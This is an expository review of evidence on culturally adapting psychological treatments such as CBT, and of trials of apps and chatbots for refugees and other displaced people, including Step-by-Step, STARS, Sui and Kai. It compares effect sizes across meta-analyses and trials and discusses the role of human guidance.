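Surface adaptation changes a treatment's wording, pictures, examples and staff. Deep adaptation responds to how people understand the cause, course and treatment of an illness. In the table, the proverb and the coffee are surface changes, and the new explanation and the new aim are deep ones.

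A translator could make all the surface changes and still give the widow an exercise that doesn't fit her problem. Heim and Kohrt (2019), in *Cultural Adaptation of Scalable Psychological Interventions*, cite *Community cognitive interviewing to inform local adaptations of an e-mental health intervention*, a study in Lebanon which found that depressed people generally kept up their necessary activities while becoming tired, sad, irritable or angry. The widow cleans houses all week, so advice to be more active might strike her as absurd. An adapter might teach her ways to calm down or share some of the work instead of giving her the activity plan.

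At that point the adapter is no longer offering behavioural activation. The main argument against deep adaptation is that it may remove whatever made the treatment work in the original trials. Surface adaptation avoids this risk and is cheaper. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem as balancing cultural fit with fidelity to the original treatment, and points out that even translation can force a choice about deep adaptation. CBT often teaches assertiveness, but Chinese has no term for it, and people in some cultures may value it less than people in others.

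Heim and Kohrt think Bernal's list is hard to use because its domains overlap (a metaphor is also language) and it was designed for in-person therapy. Their own framework has three steps. People adapting a treatment first find out how a population explains and expresses its suffering. They use this to choose the components, which include specific techniques, general ingredients such as empathic listening, and working methods such as role play or homework. They then decide how to deliver the treatment, for instance in a group or online, and make the surface changes.

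The order matters for people such as the Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland whom Heim and Kohrt mention. They saw suffering as a normal part of life, given by God or fate, which a person has to bear with endurance (*durim*). Even a well-translated leaflet that promises to cure their sadness may offer something they think impossible. Someone who began with their view when adapting the treatment might present the same techniques as a way to endure better.

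Few adaptations have gone this far. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments*, a review of depression treatments, found that adaptations mostly changed how a treatment was delivered rather than its content. In a 2017 review by Joyce Chu and Amy Leino, every adaptation changed peripheral features such as language or examples, but only 11 per cent modified a core component.

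Some programmes need no adaptation because they were developed within the culture. In one, Latina mothers told their children traditional folk tales as part of the children's treatment. Hall and colleagues found only four trials of such programmes, too few to tell whether they do better or worse than imported ones.

### Hinton's treatment for khyâl attacks

Devon Hinton's CBT for Cambodian refugees is the standard example of deep adaptation. Ordinary CBT for panic teaches patients that a racing heart is not a heart attack, and often has them bring on the sensations they fear until the sensations frighten them less. A Cambodian survivor who feels dizzy when she stands up is more likely to fear a khyâl attack, in which wind rises towards the head.

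Hinton and his colleagues therefore made khyâl attacks the target of treatment. The therapist asks about dizziness, neck pain and what the patient thinks these symptoms will lead to. Patients practise facing distressing emotions and calming them, partly through meditation and yoga-like stretching. These techniques are not specifically Cambodian, but the therapist explains each one in terms of the patient's own ideas about khyâl. Many Cambodians believe that blocked vessels at the joints drive the wind upwards, so stretching makes sense to them as treatment, while a CBT therapist can think of it as relaxation.

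Heim and Kohrt, following the psychologist Bruce Wampold, suggest that a good explanation differs enough from the patient's own to motivate her to try something new, but not so much that she rejects it. For example, a therapist might agree that a patient's dizziness is real and frightening, then show her that it passes without killing her.

Hall and colleagues' review of 78 trials included four by Hinton's group, two with Cambodian refugees, one with Vietnamese refugees and one with Latina women. Their effects were large. They were also the only trials in the review that measured culture-specific complaints, such as panic that starts with a sore neck, so they could detect changes that a standard questionnaire would miss.

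These four trials are nevertheless weak evidence that adaptation itself helps. One therapist, who spoke several languages and knew the cultures well, treated the patients in all four, and three of the trials compared the treatment with none. We therefore can't tell how much of the benefit came from the khyâl explanation, ordinary CBT, or this particular therapist. A trial in which several therapists gave Cambodians either this treatment or standard CBT would answer that question.

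### What the meta-analyses compared

Many meta-analyses of culturally adapted treatments have been done, and their average effect sizes range from 0.23 to 0.75, according to a summary in *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma*. The averages differ partly because the comparison groups received different things.

Griner and Smith made the first large attempt to answer this question in 2006. Their *Culturally Adapted Mental Health Interventions* combined 76 studies of some 25,000 people, nearly all from American minority groups, and found an average effect of 0.45. In 2011, Benish, Quintana and Wampold asked more narrowly whether adapted therapy works better than a genuine therapy that has not been adapted. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* reports that they found an effect of 0.32 across 21 studies. Hall and colleagues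 narrowed the comparison further by separating out the trials that tested two versions of the same therapy, such as CBT and adapted CBT.

Harper Shehadeh, Heim and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, studied self-help books and online programmes with little or no human support. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* is a more recent analysis of randomised trials only. Excluding six trials with extremely large effects, above 2 standard deviations, lowered its average effect from 0.78 to 0.63. Soto, Smith and colleagues, including Griner, updated Griner and Smith's work in *Cultural Adaptations and Therapist Multicultural Competence*.

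In the table, a positive number means that people who had the adapted treatment did better.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparison group received | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griner and Smith | 14 | No treatment | 0.41 |
| Griner and Smith | 48 | Another treatment | 0.40 |
| Benish, Quintana and Wampold | 21 | A genuine therapy, unadapted | 0.32 |
| Hall and colleagues | 34 | No treatment | 0.81 |
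| Hall and colleagues | 9 | The same therapy, unadapted | 0.52 |
| Harper Shehadeh and colleagues | 8 | Anything, including no treatment | 0.81 |
| *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* | 21 | No treatment or a waiting list | 0.85 |
| *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* | 30 | Some active alternative | 0.43 |
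| Soto and colleagues | 99 | Mixed | 0.50 |

### Why the estimates shrink

A treatment can beat a waiting list for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Someone listens to the patient every week, the patient starts to hope, and the techniques may work on anyone. Call the benefit of attention and hope $h$, the benefit of the techniques $t$ and the extra benefit of adaptation $a$. If these simply add up, then

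$$d_{\text{waiting list}} = h + t + a \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{same therapy, unadapted}} = a$$

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the adaptation. A trial of adapted CBT against a waiting list could find a large effect even if $a$ were zero. Comparing an adapted treatment with a different active treatment cancels most of $h$, but it mixes $a$ with any difference between the two sets of techniques.

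Hall and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, with 0.81 against no treatment and 0.52 against the same therapy unadapted. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only 0.29 for $h + t$, which would mean that ordinary therapy, including its techniques and the therapist's attention, has only a small effect in these groups. That is hard to believe, because Heim and Kohrt cite meta-analyses in which evidence-based therapies worked well in culturally diverse populations. The subtraction is rough, since the two figures come from different trials, but it suggests that 0.52 is too high.

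There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. It rests on nine studies, and its plausible range is 0.15 to 0.90. The participants were mainly Latino, African American and Asian American, and none of the studies was of refugees.

Not every review has found this shrinkage. Griner and Smith's effect sizes were nearly the same against no treatment (0.41) and against another treatment (0.40). Their studies varied widely, and their outcomes included attendance and satisfaction as well as symptoms, which may have blurred the difference. The reasoning behind the shrinkage still applies to any single trial.

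Publication bias also inflates the averages, because small trials with disappointing results often stay unpublished. To adjust for this, researchers can use a method called trim and fill to estimate how many trials are missing and add imaginary ones to balance the published set. This lowered Griner and Smith's average from 0.45 to 0.26. They concluded that publication bias was not a substantial threat because 0.26 was still statistically significant, but the correction removed about two-fifths of the effect. Soto and colleagues' estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.35 after a similar correction.

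Direct comparisons of adapted and unadapted treatments can understate the benefit of adaptation, because a therapist using the unadapted manual may still change an example or explain an idea differently when a client looks puzzled. In 2008, Stanley Huey and Antonio Polo found no significant advantage for adapted treatments among minority children and teenagers, and they thought such unrecorded changes might be part of the reason.

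A fair guess is that adapted therapy outperforms unadapted therapy by around 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who has the adapted version does better than about 62 per cent of people who have the original. This is worth having if adaptation is inexpensive, but it is far smaller than the 0.8 that comparisons between adapted therapy and no treatment suggest.

Researchers have run few direct comparisons partly because small differences require large trials. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

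$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. That is 25 per group for an effect of 0.8, about 175 for 0.3 and nearly 400 for 0.2. A team would also have to train therapists to deliver two slightly different treatments without mixing them up.

### Self-help without a therapist

Harper Shehadeh and colleagues studied self-help separately because adaptation may matter more when a book can't respond to a reader's confusion. The eight trials they reviewed, with 684 people of Chinese, Romanian, Pakistani, Japanese and Turkish background, are the closest in this section to scripted chatbots. Participants received at most an hour of human support in person, or 90 minutes by telephone or email.

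Each programme scored one point for every domain of Bernal's framework that its developers had addressed. Scores ranged from zero to seven, and each additional point was associated with an increase of 0.117 in effect size. On that estimate, the effect size of a programme with five points would be almost 0.6 larger than that of a programme with none.

The finding is tentative. The researchers note that they had nine sets of data, while guidelines call for at least ten studies in this kind of analysis. About half the trials counted only people who finished, who probably did better than those who gave up. A programme also earned a point when its developers had considered a change and decided against it. The score therefore partly measures how careful the developers were, and careful developers may build better programmes in other ways too.

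### The 2026 reviews of CBT for Arabic speakers and refugee youth

Two reviews published in the summer of 2026 cover groups closer to the displaced people a chatbot might serve. *A systematic review culturally adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CaCBT) for Arabic-speaking populations* (Driouach, Badea and Martin, 2026) includes 13 studies, six of them randomised trials. Depression, anxiety and PTSD symptoms generally fell. Most of the adaptation was to language and examples. Few developers changed the aims of therapy or its account of what causes distress, and only some drew on religion.

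The reviewers wanted to compare adapted with unadapted CBT, but most of the trials they found compared online programmes with waiting lists or with each other. These trials can suggest that CBT in Arabic helps, but not that the cultural changes make it work better. Different versions of the online programmes, such as one that has people confront memories and one that has them question their thoughts, did about equally well.

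Between 37 and 60 per cent of participants dropped out, mainly from online programmes. If people leave because a programme seems foreign to them, the remaining participants will make it look more suitable than it is. Five of the 13 studies came from the Ilajnafsy programme or closely related projects, and participants tended to be young women recruited online, through universities or in clinics. "Arabic-speaking" covers groups as different as Moroccans in France and Syrians in Jordan, and most studies reported little about such differences. In one study, researchers could not show that the treatment specifically helped people of Moroccan origin.

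*Acculturation and Culturally Adapted CBT for Refugee Youth and Families* (Calia and Mamiche Afara, 2026) reviews programmes that also took account of acculturation, the process of adjusting to life among people of another culture. It covers five studies with 523 participants aged 11 to 18, all in the United States or Australia and mostly in schools. Three studies included only refugees, and two also included other migrants. The search ended in April 2022, so the review omits more than four years of newer work.

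The adaptations went well beyond translation. One programme for Somali refugees employed Somali clinicians and a Somali go-between who helped plan treatment and visited families at home. Another added African drumming to each session and trained young people who had completed the programme to mentor the next group. Symptoms fell and daily functioning improved in most of the studies that measured them.

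However, none of the five studies had a control group. PTSD symptoms often ease without treatment, as they did among the untreated people in the debriefing trials, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. In the Somali programme, participants' PTSD and depression symptoms and their material hardships all decreased, but those who received intensive therapy did not improve significantly more than those who received lighter support. The therapy may have added little, or the lighter support may have been what the people who received it needed.

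A study of 27 Iraqi children of torture survivors is a little more persuasive, because most of them had not benefited significantly from earlier treatment, including ordinary CBT. After the adapted programme, their PTSD, depression and anxiety decreased significantly. But the programme also included daily group sessions, work with families, and help with legal and medical matters. The children may have improved because it helped with their families' practical problems, which would support the research on daily hardship more than the case for cultural adaptation.

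### Does the explanation do the work?

Benish and his co-authors also found that the only kind of adaptation that made a difference was changing the "illness myth", their term for the explanation, true or not, that a therapist gives for the patient's suffering. Therapies that changed it did better, with an effect size of about 0.21. In Hall and colleagues' analysis, matching therapists to clients by ethnicity made almost no difference.

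This supports the case for deep adaptation and fits Hinton's approach. Heim and Kohrt call the evidence weak, though, and there is reason for caution because nobody randomly assigned therapies to get a new explanation or keep the old one. Therapists who rewrote the explanation may also have known the community better or taken more care with everything else.

The rival view is that most of the benefit comes from ingredients common to all therapies, such as hope and the trust and shared explanation that the Franks found in healing across cultures. *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) compared treatments intended to be therapeutic and found that the differences in their effects clustered around zero. If CBT and a quite different therapy get the same results, replacing a Western technique with a local one may not matter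 much either.

Wampold has argued both that psychological treatments work through ingredients they share and that adapting them to a culture makes them work better. These claims are compatible because one shared ingredient is a convincing explanation of the patient's distress. On this account, CBT works for a student in Ohio partly because she already half believes that thoughts cause feelings. A Cambodian farmer needs a different explanation to get the same benefit, so adaptation supplies an ingredient that the student already gets from standard CBT.

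Researchers still disagree about whether techniques add anything of their own. Heim and Kohrt propose giving people the same exercise with different explanations. For example, one group of Cambodians could learn slow breathing as a way to calm the nervous system, and another as a way to settle khyâl. If the khyâl group improves more, the explanation matters. If both improve equally, Heim and Kohrt would credit the breathing. But hope and attention alone could also produce equal results, so the experiment would need a third group that receives equal attention but no breathing exercise. Self-help programmes suit such experiments because researchers can write two versions without training two sets of therapists.

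### Adapted treatment and chatbot replies

The effect sizes above can't predict how well a generative chatbot would work. Even the self-help trials tested finished texts that developers had prepared for one known group, usually with a person available to help, whereas a chatbot often can't identify who is reading. Even if good adaptations help, a language model may not be able to write them.

The trials also give no reason to assume that an unadapted chatbot will fail. Hall and colleagues stress that nobody has shown unadapted treatments to be ineffective for minority groups, and two versions of a treatment could both be useful despite a difference of 0.3 between them. On the common-ingredients view, a chatbot might keep some of the benefit if it comes mainly from hope and a believable explanation, but might lose whatever depends on trust in another person, however well it fits the user's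 culture.

A chatbot can use the right word without adapting the treatment as Hinton did. If a Cambodian woman writes that she felt dizzy when she stood up, the chatbot might reply that this sounds like a khyâl attack and that she should rest. The reply uses her own terms, but it also confirms what terrifies her, that wind is rising in her body, and gives her no way to find out that the feeling passes. Hinton's patients discussed that fear with a therapist over several weeks and practised exercises against it.

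## What happened when apps and chatbots were offered to displaced people?

Researchers have offered self-help programmes on phones to Syrians and other displaced people in Lebanon, Egypt, Jordan, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. The results range from a clear benefit to none. These programmes were scripted. Chatbots that allow more open conversation have been tested with other groups, including Israeli students and Ukrainian women living in war zones.

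### AI research on refugees' mental health

Kang and colleagues searched the literature up to 18 June 2026 and found 23 studies that applied some form of AI to the mental health of refugees, asylum seekers or internally displaced people. Fifteen of them tried to detect or predict a problem such as depression or PTSD. Five summarised large bodies of text, such as testimonies and tweets, and four concerned treatment or clinical support. (One study counts in two groups.)

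Most of the detection studies used survey answers to predict a person's mental health. A few used other material, including drawings by Rohingya children, recordings of speech, and the brain waves and skin conductance of mainly Ukrainian refugees in Poland. A model trained to predict a questionnaire score reproduces the questionnaire's faults, so if a PTSD checklist misses khyâl attacks, the model will too. Even a correct prediction doesn't help anyone until somebody offers treatment.

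None of the four studies on treatment or support tested whether a generative chatbot relieves refugees' distress. One team in Germany built a speech translator for psychiatric consultations, which might help patients who are reluctant to speak in front of an interpreter. Another study looked at the symptoms that Polish and Ukrainian patients reported to an automated triage service. A third had Arabic-speaking refugees and migrants in Sweden, Denmark and Germany judge CBT techniques, some adapted by AI and some by psychologists. It tested the concept and whether participants understood the techniques, but not whether the techniques helped them.

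The fourth was an ethics paper by Pozzi and De Proost about mental health chatbots for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, where a company had tried out Karim, an Arabic-language chatbot. They argued that these chatbots can impose Western ideas of therapy on people who do not share them, and that developers treat refugees as passive recipients.

Kang and colleagues left out digital programmes that do not use AI, which excludes the largest trials with displaced people.

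### Step-by-Step in Lebanon

Four trials have tested WHO's Step-by-Step program with Syrians. After an introduction, five sessions teach behavioural activation, ways to manage stress, and how to get support from other people. The user reads or listens to a conversation, laid out like a messaging app, between a doctor and a fictional person who has already recovered with the doctor's help. At the end of each session, the doctor addresses the user directly and sets an exercise.

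WHO, the Lebanese health ministry and two universities adapted the programme for Lebanese, Syrian and Palestinian people in Lebanon. This work included the interviews about depression and daily activity in Lebanon. Users choose whether the main character is a man or a woman, and whether the character is older and married with children or younger and living with parents. They can also change the character's clothes. People who cannot read can listen to everything, and the app works without a constant internet connection.

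In Lebanon, each user also had 15 minutes of contact a week, by phone or message, with a trained non-clinician helper. In the trial with 569 Syrians, users improved more than the comparison group, by 0.61 standard deviations on depression, 0.41 on anxiety, 0.39 on PTSD symptoms and 0.45 on daily functioning. A second trial, with Lebanese people, also found benefits. *From research to real-life implementation* describes Lebanon's later use of the programme outside research, which kept the weekly 15 minutes of contact.

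### Egypt: the same app with help on request

Weekly contact is the expensive part. In *Effects of a self-guided digital mental health self-help intervention for Syrian refugees*, Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2024) tested a version without it among 538 Syrians in Egypt. Users could write to a helper in the app and expect an answer within 48 hours, but nobody contacted them on a schedule. The comparison group received one short information session and could use any ordinary services.

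Three months after the programme, the app group was better off than the comparison group by 0.22 standard deviations on both distress and daily functioning. The groups did not reliably differ in PTSD symptoms or in the problems that people had named as their own. On a distress scale from 1 to 4, the app group went from 2.46 to 2.18 and the comparison group from 2.39 to 2.26. Nearly half of the app's advantage therefore came from catching up after a slightly worse start, which makes an already small effect look a little fragile.

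Another concern is that about 36 per cent of participants did not complete the last questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their scores from what similar people had reported. They calculated that the effect on distress would no longer be statistically significant if the missing app users were 3 per cent more distressed than estimated. The same would be true of the effect on functioning if their functioning were 2 per cent worse than estimated.

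Only 36.8 per cent of the app group finished four of the five sessions, and 9.4 per cent wrote to a helper, usually once. Many of these messages were about logging in or downloading data, and others asked for a referral. The helpers were not mental health professionals, though some people wanted one.

### Germany and Sweden

Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2026), in *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*, report two more trials of the same content, with 559 Syrians in Germany and 184 in Sweden. The researchers made no further adaptations because they wanted to know how well one version would work in different settings. Neither trial found a significant benefit on any measure.

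Most people given the programme hardly used it. In Germany, 37 per cent did not finish the introduction, 67 per cent did not finish the first session, and 86 per cent did not finish the fourth. In Sweden, 82 per cent did not finish the fourth session. Of the 394 people given the programme in the two countries, 58 completed it.

Those 58 did better at three months than comparison participants who finished their single information session, by 0.31 standard deviations on distress and 0.27 on PTSD symptoms. This is weak evidence that the sessions work, because people who complete four sessions alone on a phone are probably more motivated, more hopeful or less overwhelmed than people who read one page, and may improve anyway.

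The app's estimated effect on distress was 0.15 in Germany and 0.22 in Egypt, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. These results are too close to conclude that the app worked in Egypt but failed in Germany. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.22 takes about 325 people per group, by the rough sample-size formula in the discussion of adapted therapy. At three months the German trial had answers from 68 people in one group and 104 in the other, so it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the Egyptian one.

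The evidence that the countries differed is stronger for functioning. In Egypt the app group ended about 2 points better off on a 48-point scale, and in Germany about 1 point worse off. Only 48 people in Sweden answered the final questionnaire, so the results there add little.

The larger gap lies between Lebanon and the other three. Dropout is the obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because 60 to 70 per cent of users in Lebanon also failed to finish. Suppose a share $p$ of the users complete the programme and gain $d_c$ standard deviations each, while those who leave early gain $d_l$. The average effect over everybody is then

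$$d = p\,d_c + (1-p)\,d_l$$

In Lebanon, $p$ was about 0.35 and $d$ for depression was 0.61. If the people who left early had gained nothing, the completers would have gained about 1.7 standard deviations, roughly twice what counts as a large effect, which is hard to believe for five short sessions on a phone. Either people who left early also benefited, perhaps from a conversation or two with a helper, or the estimates for people who stopped answering questionnaires were too optimistic, or both. The same calculation for Egypt gives completers a gain of 0.6 standard deviations, which is high for self-help but not implausible.

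### STARS in Jordan

The strongest result for a chatbot with displaced people among its users comes from Jordan, where WHO's scripted chatbot STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress) is called Salam. It sends short messages, and the user taps one of several prepared answers. According to *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention*, this gives a feeling of choice, although everyone ultimately receives the same content.

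*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) compared ten STARS chatbot lessons plus five weekly support calls with enhanced usual care among 344 distressed young adults. Three months after treatment, the STARS group's anxiety was 0.70 standard deviations lower and its depression 0.61 lower. Wellbeing, functioning and people's sense of control over their lives also improved. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest.

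People also kept using the chatbot. *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* (Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants completed an average of 7.4 lessons and that two-thirds finished at least seven. Elrha, the charity that funded the trial, reports in its summary, *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, that participants answered about four of the five calls on average.

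How well these results apply to refugees is less certain. Elrha confirms that Syrian refugees took part. The trial plan, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress* (Akhtar, de Graaff and colleagues, 2024), opened the study to anyone aged 18 to 21 living in Jordan who scored high enough on a distress questionnaire. The researchers planned to split Syrians and other foreigners evenly between the two groups, and to do the same with Jordanians and Palestinians. This keeps the comparison fair, but the effects of 0.70 and 0.61 are averages over all these nationalities, so the effect among Syrians could be smaller or larger.

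The trial also cannot show how much the chatbot contributed. The young people who used it had five weekly 15-minute calls, while the comparison group received basic information about stress and no calls. Regular calls from someone who remembered them might have made the young people feel better, whatever the chatbot sent. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a group with the calls but no chatbot, or the chatbot but no calls.

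STARS also raises doubts about whether deep cultural adaptation is essential. Young people in several countries helped to design it, and it tells stories about unemployment, family conflict and pressure to do well in education. After translating it into Arabic, the team asked young people in Jordan whether each part was understandable, relevant and acceptable, then did another round of testing focused on wording and presentation. But the lessons are ordinary CBT. One is titled "Emotions are not our enemies", another teaches people to challenge their thoughts, and the breathing exercises are the kind chatbots recommend everywhere. These ideas may suit people in Jordan well enough, or they may suit 18-to-21-year-olds who are used to phones much better than they would suit their grandparents.

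### The Sui app in Switzerland

The Sui app was built more closely around refugees' own situation than Step-by-Step or STARS. The Swiss Red Cross and researchers developed it with Arabic-speaking refugees. It has nine chapters on practical matters such as housing, work, residence permits and bringing family to Switzerland, and a smaller set on topics such as stress, sleep and chronic pain. Users can open whatever they need in any order. This design closely fits the research on daily hardship.

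Stoeckli, Zoellner and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial support for Arabic-speaking refugees residing in Switzerland (Sui app)*, randomly assigned 170 people to the app alone, the app with weekly messages from an Arabic-speaking peer, or a waiting list. About two-thirds were Syrian, and many lived in asylum centres. After eight weeks the researchers found no significant effect on quality of life, depression, anxiety, PTSD symptoms or current hardships. The waiting-list group had less anxiety by then than either app group, but it had also started with less.

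Half of the people given the app used it for no more than 13.1 minutes in eight weeks, and 23 of the 136 never logged in. About 51 per cent finished some part of a practical chapter, compared with 35 per cent for a psychological one. Earlier apps were also little used. Stoeckli and colleagues cite a self-guided app for PTSD symptoms among Syrian refugees in Germany, which people used for an average of 42.5 minutes in four weeks and which also brought no benefit.

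People still liked the app. Satisfaction averaged about 2.8 out of 4, and in 41 interviews most participants called the information helpful, clear and relevant. Hardly anyone objected to the app on cultural grounds. Participants complained instead that it lacked concrete steps they could take or did not address their own case.

The trial was a fairly weak test of whether the psychological chapters can relieve distress, because Stoeckli and colleagues admitted any recent Arabic-speaking arrival, distressed or not. Participants rated their quality of life not much lower than people in general do, so they had less room to improve than those in the Step-by-Step trials. Still, Sui meets the criteria of comprehension and concept more convincingly than the other programmes, but it produced no measurable benefit.

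### Chatbots that hold a conversation

Liana Spytska's 2025 trial, *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, compared an AI chatbot called Friend with human therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Half used the chatbot every day, and the others had an hour with a therapist three times a week. Scores on two standard anxiety scales fell by 30 and 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 and 50 per cent with the therapists.

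The women treated by therapists improved more, but they also got three hours of therapy a week, far more than almost any refugee could hope for. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of either group's improvement would have happened anyway or came from filling in the same questionnaire twice. The women were a trauma-affected population because they were living through the war, but Ukrainians who stay in a shelled town have different problems from those who have started again in Poland.

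The largest relevant trial took place in Israel between April and October 2025. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, to weekly group therapy with psychologists, or to a waiting list. Kai offers exercises from CBT and related therapies, daily questions about mood, and open conversation at any hour. Software monitors for signs of danger and reports them to clinicians. Because Kai combines prepared exercises with open conversation, the trial can't isolate the effect of conversation alone.

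Anxiety in the Kai group ended about 2 points lower than in either of the other groups on a scale from 0 to 21, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Depression was about 2 points lower than in the waiting-list group, and wellbeing was higher than in both other groups. PTSD symptoms were no different.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports scores from what appears to be the same trial, with 977 students. Anxiety in the Kai group fell from 7.2 to 6.3. On the waiting list it rose from 7.5 to 8.7, and in group therapy it rose by just as much. More than half of Kai's advantage over the waiting list came from students on the waiting list getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during those months, which Shoshani described as a time of prolonged national stress. But the group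 therapy, which consisted of weekly sessions with licensed psychologists, did no better than the waiting list, so it may not have been a good standard to compare Kai against.

The PTSD result doesn't show whether Kai would help someone with nightmares about an arrest, because the students had very few symptoms to begin with. They averaged 4.4 on a short PTSD questionnaire, where people of their age outside clinics typically score about 4.0, and their scores fell slightly in all three groups. Shoshani thinks trauma may need specialised treatment and human relationships, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. That may be right, but this trial provides little evidence for or against it.

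Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The participants were university students in their own country, about 23 years old and around 98 per cent Jewish. The trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek ordinary therapy. This might be a loss in a country with therapists but would hardly matter in a camp that has none.

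Other evidence on generative chatbots applies even less directly to displaced people. A trial tested Therabot, which runs on a large language model, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, according to a summary on The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research. The comparison group was again on a waiting list.

### The trials side by side

The effect sizes below compare each programme with its comparison group, and a positive number favours the programme. "Finished" means completing at least four of the five Step-by-Step sessions or seven of the ten STARS lessons.

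| Programme and country | People | Human support | Use | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-Step, Lebanon | 569 Syrians | 15 minutes a week | 30 to 40% finished | Depression 0.61, PTSD symptoms 0.39 |
| Step-by-Step, Egypt | 538 Syrians | On request, used by 9% | 37% finished | Distress 0.22, functioning 0.22, no effect on PTSD symptoms |
| Step-by-Step, Germany | 559 Syrians | On request, used by 15% | 14% finished | No significant effect |
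| Step-by-Step, Sweden | 184 Syrians | On request, used by 8% | 18% finished | No significant effect |
| STARS, Jordan | 344 young adults, some of them Syrian refugees | Five weekly calls | 67% finished | Anxiety 0.70, depression 0.61 |
| Sui, Switzerland | 170 Arabic-speaking refugees | None, or weekly messages from a peer | Median of 13 minutes | No significant effect |
| Friend, Ukraine | 104 women in war zones | None | Daily, by design | Anxiety fell 30 to 35%, against 45 to 50% with therapists |
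| Kai, Israel | 995 students | Clinicians on call for emergencies | 61% active after 12 weeks | Anxiety about 0.4, no effect on PTSD symptoms |

The percentages in the column on use are only loosely comparable, because being active after 12 weeks is easier than completing a course. The trials also recruited different sorts of people, and someone who signs up at a clinic is likely to persist longer than someone who taps an advertisement.

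### Why the same programme did better in some places

Burchert and colleagues' trials come unusually close to a natural experiment because they offered the same sessions to Syrians in four countries. Syrian culture alone therefore can't explain why the programme helped in Beirut and had no visible effect in Berlin. A lack of distress in Europe doesn't explain it either, because on the same scale from 1 to 4, participants began at 2.42 in Egypt, 2.53 in Germany and 2.47 in Sweden.

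Differences in human guidance fit the pattern of results best. The two programmes with regular calls or messages from a helper, in Lebanon and Jordan, have the largest effects in the table. Where people had to ask for help, hardly anyone did, and the effects were small or absent. The Lebanon trial was also the only one of a programme for displaced people to find a clear effect on PTSD symptoms, though STARS did not measure them. Research on digital self-help in general also suggests that guidance helps. Burchert and colleagues cite a recent trial with migrants in Italy that found benefits from another WHO self-help programme, offered with weekly support as part of a package of care.

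Guidance was not the only difference between the Lebanon trial and the other three. Its researchers admitted people with at least moderate depression, whereas the others used a looser measure of distress, and a programme built for depression should do better among depressed people. Also, Sui was the only trial here that randomised whether people had a helper, and it found no difference between the app with peer messages and the app without them.

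The Sui messages were weak guidance, though. Peers wrote them from templates, and fewer than half of the recipients replied. Some people did not notice the messages, and others thought a bot had written them. Those who exchanged messages valued the contact. I would guess that a phone call from someone who is clearly human helps more than a message that might be from a bot, but nobody has tested this with refugees.

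Who the helper is may also matter. In Egypt the helpers were Syrian refugees with some training in psychology, and users pointed out that they were not professionals. Burchert and colleagues suggest that many users expected more directive care, in which an expert contacts patients and tells them what to do. Dardas and colleagues found a similar expectation in Jordan, where some people wanted support from qualified staff. A patient in Alexandria may therefore see a helper who waits for a message as uninterested, even if a psychologist in Berlin might consider the waiting respectful. If so, "contact on demand" was a cultural choice that was never adapted.

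Cultural fit is a possible explanation. The adapters of Step-by-Step worked with people living in Lebanon, so the characters' lives should feel most familiar there, somewhat less so in Egypt, and least in Germany and Sweden. The benefits follow the same order. Many people also left during or just after the introduction, where they first meet the characters. Someone worrying about a German language exam or a family reunification form may have decided within minutes that the story had little to do with their own life.

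Sui is the main evidence against the idea that cultural fit keeps people using a programme. It was about Switzerland, refugees helped make it, and people praised its relevance, but few spent long with it. Cultural fit still seems worth having for other reasons, including not insulting people, and it may be necessary before a programme can help. Judging by these trials, it is not enough to keep people coming back, and it does not replace a helper.

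Circumstances in the host country probably mattered too, but their effects are harder to isolate because so many of them differ at once. In Germany and Sweden about half of the participants had started university, compared with 13 per cent in Egypt. Unemployment was 16 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in the Lebanese trial. People who work or study have less time for an app and, at least in principle, more alternatives, although Germany mostly limits newly arrived refugees to treatment for acute illness and pain for about a year and a half.

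Recruitment also differed. In Egypt, a charity that refugees already knew told them about the programme. In Germany and Sweden, the pandemic prevented most in-person outreach, so the researchers relied on advertisements and later on Syrian influencers, who brought in many people during the campaign but few afterwards. Anonymous users who arrive through an influencer's link can leave without disappointing anyone. Trust in whoever offered the programme may be one thing the European trials lacked compared with the Lebanese and Egyptian ones.

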